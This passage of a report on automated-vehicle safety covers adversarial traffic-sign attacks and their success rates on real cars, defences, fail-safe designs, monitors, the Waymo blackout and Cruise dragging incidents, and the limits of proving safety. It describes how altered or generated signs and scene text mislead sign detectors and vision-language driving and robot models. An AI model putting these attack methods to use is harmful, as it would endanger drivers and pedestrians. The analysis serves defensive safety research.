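| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful attacks both targeted C2's stop-sign function and worked in all three runs. No attack worked against the same car's speed-limit function. FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unidentified commercial car, but it never worked in these tests. A high score on research networks was therefore a poor predictor of success against a car.

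The reason C2 was so easy to mislead is unknown. The team raises the possibility that manufacturers tune their software to avoid false alarms. If C2 reports a stop sign only when its score is very high, an alteration only has to lower the score a little for C2 to miss the sign.

Three runs per combination is very few. An alteration that worked half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 combinations that failed may work some of the time, though hardly all of them. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

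### How sign memory changes the odds

The cars may have resisted the altered signs partly because they keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign every time. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds of its disappearance.

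With sign memory, a car needs to detect a real sign only once on the way. Someone who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every look, while someone who wants the car to register a false sign has to succeed only once. If the car takes n independent looks and the attack works with probability p at each:

- hiding a real sign succeeds with probability pⁿ;
- making a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

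| Looks | Hiding attack that works in 90% of looks | False sign that works in 10% of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

After ten looks, the weak attack succeeds almost twice as often as the strong one.

Treating the ten looks as independent is a simplification, as it was for false braking, because successive images are so alike. If all ten looks always gave the same result, the chances would stay at 90% and 10%. On a real approach to a sign, the chances must lie between these extremes.

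Speed also affects how well hiding attacks work on cars with sign memory. From 50 metres away, a car reaches the sign in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but in less than 4 seconds at 30 mph (48 km/h). If the car checks for the sign once a second, an attack that hides it in 90% of checks would succeed in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The car-park tests may therefore have made these attacks look weaker than they would be on a street.

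Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures. They divide the approach into k equal stretches and record the share of images in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₖ. SysHA estimates the chance of hiding a sign for a whole approach, and SysAA the chance of making a false one appear:

SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)^(d/(kvt))

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ))^(d/(kvt))

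Here d is the distance from which the software can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time the software needs to detect and store a sign. The software can therefore check for the sign d/(vt) times, and dividing by k spreads these checks evenly over the stretches.

In an invented example, the software can detect a sign from 30 metres, the car travels at 30 mph and the storage time is half a second, so the software checks for the sign about 4.5 times during the approach. An attack works in every image from the far half of the approach and in half the images from the near half, for an average success rate of 75%. The chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is only 21% (0.5 to the power of 2.24, the number of checks in the near half). An attack with the same record at making a false sign appear would succeed every time, because it needs to work in only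 one check.

The team applied the measures to attacks on research networks whose internal numbers the attacker knows. RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of images on average, but its SysHA was only 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. A version of SIB that makes a false stop sign appear worked in only about a third as many images as the hiding version, but its SysAA was 87.6%. Most earlier papers reported averages over images, so they probably overstated the danger of hidden signs and understated the danger of false ones.

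Sign memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. C1, the only car without it, resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack misled, C2, had it. It is not known what made C1's software robust.

A designer could make a car less likely to store false signs by requiring several detections before it stores any sign. If the car needed three detections in ten independent looks, the false sign in the table would succeed 7% of the time instead of 65%. But the car would also need three detections of a real sign, so the hiding attack would succeed 93% of the time instead of 35%.

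Changing one sign into another is harder to analyse, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. Software that updates its reading as the vehicle approaches a speed-limit sign would use the last reading before the vehicle passes it, while software that keeps its original reading would use the first.

### Attacks since late 2025

The most worrying newer result concerns false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator, software that makes pictures from written descriptions. Their method, DiffSign, steers the generator towards pictures that a sign detector registers as a particular sign but people take for something else, such as street art. Two members of this team also worked on the NDSS study.

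| Where the team tested DiffSign | Result |
|---|---|
| A research detector, on outdoor video of printed pictures | False sign registered in 83.3% of images |
| A driving simulator | Car stopped for a false stop sign in 10 of 10 runs |
| Two production cars | False sign displayed in 97% of passes |

In the simulator, SIB and two versions of another older attack never made the car stop. The team attributes this to range, since their picture misled the detector from as far as 30 metres away, while SIB worked only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

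The 97% is compatible with the 6.67% from the NDSS tests because the earlier attacks were meant to hide signs and the newer ones to make false signs appear, which sign memory makes much easier. The two studies may also have used different cars. Still, 97% on production cars is strong evidence that some current systems accept false signs. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a warning about children crossing. An experimenter watched the car's displays, so the result does not show that either car would have braked.

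DiffSign's pictures were not especially well disguised. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, and 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

Ji and colleagues used an "edge-patch" attack, which leaves the main content of a sign untouched so that drivers will not notice the change. They tested it on four research classifiers but not in a simulator or on a car. On digital pictures, its best success rate against each classifier ranged from 80% to 92%. They also printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from up to 1.5 metres away. The prints misled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43% to 52%.

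Success fell as the phone moved further away, and the distances tested were very short. If a print was 20 cm wide, photographing it from 1.5 metres was like photographing a 75 cm sign from less than 6 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in about 0.4 seconds. The experiment shows that the alteration survives printing, but not that it would work at the distances from which a car has to read a sign.

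Some attacks leave no mark on the sign. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light, which people cannot see. They report high success rates against 12 recognition models, using two real signs at distances of up to 20 metres. This is more realistic than using photographs of small prints, but the study tested models rather than cars. A car may use a different camera and has several chances to read the sign.

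Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, can give printed words in a scene more weight than the rest of the scene. *CHAI* (2025) cites at least five proposed driving systems based on these models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. The benchmark tested general-purpose models on pictures, so it is weak evidence of how often a driving system would go wrong.

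*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes CHAI as demonstrating that text in a scene can also influence a robotic agent's actions. The paper itself studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. In a car, this delay could be as harmful as a wrong answer, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres each second.

A driving system can't ignore all text, since many road signs consist of words. It has to obey a temporary closure sign and disregard an advertisement a few metres away, even if both contain the word "stop".

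### How serious the threat is

In their studies, Wang, Ma, Ji and their colleagues altered the signs themselves, under controlled conditions. The studies show what is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked traffic this way. Ordinary misreadings, by contrast, have a long record on public roads, including the wrong speed limits in Thatcham's tests and Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes.

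An attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction can simply remove or cover the stop sign, which also misleads human drivers and requires no knowledge of neural networks. An adversarial alteration is useful mainly to someone who wants to affect automated cars without human drivers noticing.

If people can still read an altered stop sign, an attentive driver can limit the harm by braking when the car does not. A false sign is harder to deal with, because the driver's first indication may be the car braking. A driverless car has no driver to correct it, though a stored map that lists the stop sign would help.

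The threat deserves attention because one altered sign could mislead every passing car that runs the same software, and because a successful attack might go unrecognised. If a car missed a stop sign and crashed, its log would show no stop sign whether a hedge had blocked the sign or someone had altered it, so investigators would have to examine the sign itself.

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial systems in general, but they do not treat low transfer as a guarantee. They stress that two attacks worked every time, and they reported their results to the manufacturers. An attacker who has chosen one car model needs only one alteration that works on it, and two of the six worked on C2's stop-sign function. Averages from older methods can also become outdated quickly, as DiffSign's results show.

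Present evidence suggests that ordinary misreadings are a bigger problem for road safety than deliberately altered signs, and a better reason to improve sign recognition today. Among altered signs, false signs deserve more attention than hidden ones because a car's memory of the signs it has detected makes false signs more effective, and because the newer attacks already work on production cars.

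### What the defences cost

A defence can block some attacks and still make the car more dangerous. Ma and colleagues tested three programs that remove suspicious areas from an image before the detector reads it. With one of them, NutNet, the DiffSign attack succeeded 44% of the time, compared with about 82% against an undefended detector in the team's digital tests. But the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. At that rate, a car that remembered every sign it detected and had ten independent chances to detect each one would still miss about two-thirds of the real signs it passed.

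Another of the programs, NAPGuard, let the detector find 97% of genuine signs but gave essentially no protection against DiffSign, which succeeded 83% of the time. According to the team, DiffSign's pictures resemble genuine signs too closely for these programs to tell them apart, so a program tends to remove both or leave both in place.

Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to give more weight to lettering. When they had the generator leave the lettering off a stop sign, only 19% of people still recognised it, but the detector recognised it in 82% of images. If a detector required the word "STOP", the attacker would have to include it, and people would then notice the false sign. This seems promising for ordinary detectors but could backfire for vision-language models, because printed words mislead them.

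A more recent defence, LAMDA, changes the sign reader. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested it on photographs of a real speed-limit sign altered with RP2. Four networks each read the sign from four distances, up to 4.6 metres. They were right in 6 of 16 cases without the defence and 12 with it. The improvement is substantial but comes from one altered sign at close range. The attacks also targeted fixed models instead of the defended network, and an attacker who targeted that network might do better.

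Adversarial training, which Yan and Yin consider one of the two most promising defences, uses the same idea. During training, a search repeatedly looks for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered pictures. This prepares it for the kinds of change that the search covers, but a picture from an image generator may contain a different kind.

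Their other choice, randomized smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise to the picture many times, reads each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. No change smaller than a radius R can then alter the result, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of any other answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The software estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability but not certainty.

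The guarantee covers only small changes. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the radius R is about 1.16. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. Changing each number in just 1% of the picture by 0.5 gives a change of size about 11, almost ten times the radius. More noise would increase the radius, but it would also make genuine signs harder to read.

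Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hidden signs needs to succeed at only one look, because a car with sign memory then stores the sign. A defence against false signs has to succeed at every look, since a single failure lets the car store the false sign. If the defence has a 90% chance of removing a false sign at each of ten independent looks, the car still registers the sign in about 65% of approaches.

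## Designs that fail safely

Every sign reader makes mistakes, and defences against altered signs prevent only some of them. Engineers therefore also try to design the rest of the machine so that a misreading does little harm.

### Proof before proceeding

The oldest way to make a machine fail safely is to let it move only while it has current evidence that moving is safe. If a reading is missing, late or contradictory, the machine stops. For example, a broken wire in a railway track circuit turns the signal red.

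In software, a permission can have an expiry time. Suppose a control centre tells a train every second that the next 2 km are clear, and each message is valid for three seconds. If the radio fails, the train starts braking within three seconds. If the centre instead sent a message only when there was danger, a failed radio would leave the train running at full speed.

The rule protects against a missing reading, but not against a false reading that indicates it is safe to continue. The relay in Washington and the gauge at Buncefield both gave false readings of this kind.

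Failing safely is harder on roads because a driver needs no signal for most of a journey. A car that misses a stop sign can't tell the junction from one where it has priority, and it can't stop everywhere it detects no sign. A map of which junctions have signs lets the car follow something closer to the railway rule. It can proceed without detecting a sign only where the map lists none, and treat a missing sign anywhere else as a fault.

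### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares a reading with information that the designers supplied or the system already has. It needs little computing power, and engineers can inspect its rule line by line.

| Check | What goes in | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The reading and a list of possible values | A 15 mph limit on a British public road | A 20 limit that the software reads as 70 |
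| Rate of change | Two readings and the time between them | A vehicle that seems to jump 15 metres closer in a tenth of a second | A stuck gauge, whose reading never changes |
| Map | The reading, the car's position and the map | A red light where the map lists no signal | An error in the map itself |
| Recent history | The reading and those from the last few seconds | A pedestrian who vanishes from the middle of the road | A pedestrian whom the sensors never detected |

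The rate-of-change check accepts a new reading xₜ only if

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≤ r × Δt

where xₜ₋₁ is the previous reading, Δt is the time between the two and r is the fastest change the designers consider possible. Two cars that approach each other at 144 km/h each close at 80 metres per second, so with r = 80 the check allows a change of 8 metres in a tenth of a second and rejects the 15-metre jump.

Designers must also decide what the software does after it rejects a reading. If it keeps the previous value, the car drives smoothly, but the software may discard the first sign of a real emergency, since emergencies also produce unusual readings. It is safer to require more evidence to reject a reading that would stop the car than to reject one that would let it continue.

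### Voting and shared causes

Redundancy means having several sensors measure the same thing. If two sensors disagree, there is a fault, but the system can't determine which sensor is wrong, so it usually has to stop. With three, it can go by the majority.

Suppose each of three sensors gives a wrong answer with probability p, and their errors are independent. The vote fails in two ways:

- Exactly two sensors are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p).
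- All three are wrong, with probability p³.

If three sensors each fail independently with probability p, a majority vote among them fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.01, the vote fails about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 100 times for a single sensor.

Suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once. That cause alone makes the vote fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 10 times in 10,000. The remaining independent failures, with p = 0.009, add about 2 more, so the vote fails about 12 times in 10,000.

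| Share of failures with a common cause | Failed votes in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 50% | 51 |
| All | 100 |

With a share of 10%, adding a fourth or fifth sensor could not bring the figure below 10 if the same cause disabled those sensors too. Removing that cause would help much more.

Fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time, because it washes out the camera's image and its droplets scatter the lidar's laser pulses. Radar uses much longer waves, which mostly pass through fog. If the camera and the lidar both show an empty road while the radar detects a lorry, a majority vote discards the only correct reading. The system should therefore give a sensor less weight in conditions known to impair it.

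Three sensors may all measure a car's position correctly, but if the software looks up that position in one faulty map, it will still assign the car to the wrong lane.

Networks can also fail together because they share training data, and this cause is harder to notice. Three networks with different designs may all misread a new kind of roadworks sign because none of their training pictures included it. Because they agree, the wrong answer then looks more reliable than it would from a single network.

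A majority vote also treats missed detections and false alarms as equally bad, while other voting rules give priority to avoiding one or the other. The table assumes that each sensor independently misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of clear scenes.

| The vehicle stops if an obstacle is reported by | Real obstacles missed | Clear scenes with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3% |
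| Two of the three | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | About 3% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first rule stops the vehicle in 3% of clear scenes. That could be acceptable for a slow train in a yard, but a car doing so on a motorway would soon cause a crash.

### Monitors with a veto

Unlike a neural network, the runtime monitor that accepts or rejects its output can be small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

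The KI-LOK rail project used a version called certified control. According to Gruteser and colleagues, the complex system has to supply a "certificate" with all the information needed to justify its output. For a railway signal, this includes the part of the image where the network found the signal. The monitor checks that evidence against written rules before the train acts on the output. Because the monitor does not search for signals itself, it can be short and always give the same result for the same input. Engineers can then certify it with the methods they already use for railway software.

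The monitor catches detections that lack good evidence, but not signals that the network misses. It also works from the same image as the network, so it cannot recover details hidden by glare. A separate sensor would help, but the monitor would then need its own software to interpret the readings, making it more complex. A monitor can also do harm by rejecting correct readings, as KI-LOK's did with stop signals.

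A monitor that can reject a vehicle's plans is useful only if the vehicle has something safer to do. If the monitor rejects a plan to steer round an obstacle at 100 km/h, the car still needs a path to follow. One solution is for the monitor to approve only plans that end in a safe stop. If it rejects the next plan, the car completes the last approved one and stops. The stop is safe only if other traffic behaves as the monitor assumes.

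### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

Another kind of monitor is designed to detect images unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so that the car can slow down or request help.

One method uses the network's features, the numbers to which it reduces a picture just before it chooses an answer. Engineers run the training pictures through the network and record the average μ and the typical spread σ of each feature for each class. For a new picture with features z, the monitor calculates the distance D from each class:

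D² = Σ ((zⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features j. Suppose there are only two, which for stop signs average 4.0 and 1.0, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.2. A picture with features 4.5 and 1.2 has D² = 1 + 1 = 2, which is ordinary. One with features 2.5 and 2.0 has D² = 9 + 25 = 34. If it is just as far from every other class, the monitor flags it as unfamiliar. Fuller versions also allow for features that rise and fall together.

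Another method uses the network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. If the scores are low for every class, the picture may not belong to any of them. A third method is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, since they often differ more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones.

All three need a threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers commonly set it so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. That setting would be useless in a car, because at ten images a second the monitor would flag a familiar image every two seconds on average. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

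These monitors are generally better at rejecting pictures unrelated to the task, such as a cat shown to a sign reader, than at rejecting unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training pictures. The second kind matters more on the road, where a foreign stop sign or a new type of barrier may have features very close to those of a familiar class.

Tesla's degradation detection system only has to recognise glare, fog and dust, which its engineers knew about in advance. This is easier than recognising problems that nobody anticipated. Yet in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, which are the most recent public evidence from real roads, the system missed these conditions or warned too late. The crashes do not give a detection rate, because they leave out all the drives on which the system worked, but they give little reason for confidence that such a system would detect unexpected problems.

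Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss many of the errors described so far, because they involve familiar sights, such as a green light for the neighbouring lane or a speed limit sign on an exit road.

### Limits on where and when

A company can also keep its vehicles out of conditions they handle badly by restricting their use by road type, location, time and weather. This works even when the sensors cannot detect the hazard, because the vehicles never encounter it.

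*Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, according to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the company limits its driverless taxis at night because pets are hard to see. Waymo similarly restricts its cars in areas at risk of flooding, and a car that stays away doesn't have to judge the depth of the water.

The limits don't cover hazards that arise without warning, such as a burst water main on a dry day. They also do little for cars already on the road when conditions change. Those cars need a safe way to stop or leave.

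### What kind of stop

When a check fails, a driverless car normally makes some kind of stop. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, graded its responses by how much driving ability the car still had. The scheme appears in a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
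|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A safety system, in a tolerable way | Completes its trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Something that reduces its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

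This order is sensible because pulling over protects other traffic but requires more working equipment than stopping in the lane. However, a car can choose the right stop only if it has the right information about its surroundings. Two cases in San Francisco show how stopping or pulling over can itself cause harm.

### Cars that waited during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

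Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the state regulator that some signals failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for heavy traffic and other ordinary reasons, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals.

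Delays build up quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt answer. At 25, the backlog grows by 5 a minute, so after half an hour 150 requests are waiting and a new one waits seven and a half minutes for an answer.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and also covers the police, fire and emergency departments. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold.

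The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly. SFMTA says it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut using its records. It also believes many incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency.

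Waiting at a dark junction is a reasonable precaution for a single car, but the power cut led many cars to ask for help at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which could have weakened the cars' link to their assistants, though Waymo blames the number of requests. Stanford CIS adds that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent.

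Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars usually recognised the dark signals. But making a car wait for an answer, however long the queue, was also a software design choice.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for confirmation. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests. This should reduce the queues, but it removes some human checks when junctions are most chaotic. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can handle these junctions, although the figure probably includes crossings that an assistant confirmed.

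### A car that moved too soon

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Exponent's report traces the decision to a misreading of the collision:

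1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
2. The software worked out the wrong position for her and recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one.
3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision counted as less severe, so the car was to stop in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so it drove forward.
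5. The trapped woman resisted the car's movement, and its left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The software detected this mismatch 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

A plausibility check on the wheels ended the dragging, even though the software had not recognised that anyone was under the car. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

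Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In a sense, the car did what its designers had programmed it to do after a minor side collision.

After a crash, the software treated any unidentified object as a person, so its failure to classify the woman consistently did not affect the response. It had no similar safeguard for uncertainty about her position. If it had treated an uncertain position as a frontal collision, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

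A wide-angle camera on the left side also showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise for blocking traffic may have encouraged its designers to have the car clear the lane quickly. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and says it updated the software to address the causes.

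The fallback should depend on why the car stopped and how long it has been there. After a collision, waiting ten seconds does little harm and moving can be fatal. Waiting ten seconds at a dark junction is also harmless, but after ten minutes the car may be holding up an ambulance. A car that gets no answer at a junction could, for example, creep to the kerb after a minute or two if its sensors show a clear path, but a car that has just hit something should stay put until a person has checked.

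### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds radar and lidar. *US-Behörde vertieft Prüfung von Teslas Selbstfahr-Technik*, in trend, explains that Tesla would have a considerable cost advantage if cameras alone proved good enough. Rivals and many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough in poor visibility.

In a Twitter post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk defended dropping radar by arguing that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. He also claimed that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise.

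Adding a sensor can make a reading worse if the software combines the sensors badly. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically wrong by 1 metre and a radar's by 3 metres, with independent errors. A plain average of the two is typically wrong by √(1² + 3²) / 2, or about 1.6 metres, worse than the camera alone. If the software weights each sensor by its reliability, the typical error falls to 1 / √(1/1² + 1/3²), or about 0.95 metres. Musk's claim could therefore have been true of Tesla's software at the time without being a good argument against radar in general.

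A better argument for cameras is that interpretation is often the weak point. A car needs cameras to read lamp colours and most signs anyway, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes despite their extra sensors. The Cruise car had lidar, yet the clearest evidence of the trapped woman was in a camera image that the software failed to interpret. Koopman, who does not advocate camera-only driving, writes that sensors and fast reactions "only present the possibility of safety". On this view, a company might do more good by spending its lidar money on better software.

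The case for combining cameras with radar or lidar is strongest when glare removes image detail that no software can restore. Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so they do not depend on sunlight or street lamps. Jalopnik claims that the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla inquiry have little effect on either sensor. That is fair for glare, but it understates how much thick fog affects lidar.

A second kind of sensor can also reveal that the first has failed. If the camera image shows an empty road and the radar detects a stationary car, the disagreement is a reason to slow down. A camera-only car has to use the same poor images to detect that its cameras can't see properly, and Tesla's cars have not always done this. The fact that people drive by sight is also weaker support for camera-only cars than it may seem, because people can lower a visor or move their heads, and they still crash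 in glare.

For driverless cars, current evidence favours combining cameras with other sensors, mainly because the other sensors provide a check that does not depend on the camera. It does not rule out that a camera-only car could be safe enough. Comparing Tesla's crash record with Waymo's would not settle the question, because the companies also differ in software, maps, roads and use of human drivers.

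Tesla may have more useful data. Jalopnik reports that the company switched off the radar in older cars through a software update. Tesla could compare how often those cars crashed or braked for no reason in glare and fog before and after the change, though other software updates from the same period would make the result less clear.

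## Showing that a system is safe enough

Extra sensors, runtime monitors and carefully chosen stops should make a vehicle safer, but its maker still has to show how safe it is. The most obvious evidence is a long period of operation without a dangerous failure. Showing a very low failure rate this way takes more driving than any company can do before it launches a service.

### What failure-free hours can show

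Suppose a system fails dangerously λ times an hour on average, and its failures are independent. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is

e^(−λT)

If a system failed at a constant rate of 3/T per hour, the chance of it running for T hours without a failure would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So after T hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T per hour.

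The table applies this rule to an invented fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day. The hours match those in Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

| Dangerous failures to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 2 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 1.7 years |
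| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 17 years |

A single dangerous failure along the way would raise the last requirement from 300 million hours to about 474 million.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examined a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over its first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that an aircraft needs. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

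In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets of autonomous cars would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

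Driverless taxis have accumulated miles much faster than that. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's figures of 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million around the middle of 2026. But it drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public, so it could not have used them to justify the launch.

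Waymo's total is also small compared with the strictest target in the table. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 200 million miles is 10 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would only rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 3.3 million hours.

### Hours that should not count

Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the calculation is valid only if the company detects every failure and future inputs have the same distribution as those in the record.

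Assessors can easily overlook a difference in inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of trouble-free operation with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence.

Detecting every failure is particularly hard when the failures are misreadings. If a car misses a closure sign and drives through the empty closed lane without hitting anything, its log may look like that of an ordinary trip. The company would then count that time as failure-free.

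The log also needs enough detail to distinguish types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a runtime monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" does not show how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that such data can make a system look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Some decisions are also hard to grade. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that does not show whether braking was necessary.

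Engineers can combine driving records with other evidence, such as design reviews and simulations. Bayesian inference does this by starting with a degree of confidence in the system and updating it as results come in. This reduces the driving needed, but the starting confidence has to be justified, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that it would have to be very strong to demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

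### When the software or the road changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. If the invented fleet of 4,000 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.4 million hours. Those hours could at best rule out a rate above 1 in 480,000 hours, a limit about 200 times weaker than the strictest target in the table.

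Throwing away all the earlier evidence seems wasteful when an update changes little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to keep part of it. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter and now has to drive there in summer. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

- The car's chance of failure in a winter driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000, with 80% confidence.
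- The same is true in summer, again with 80% confidence.
- Summer is no more dangerous than winter, with 90% confidence.

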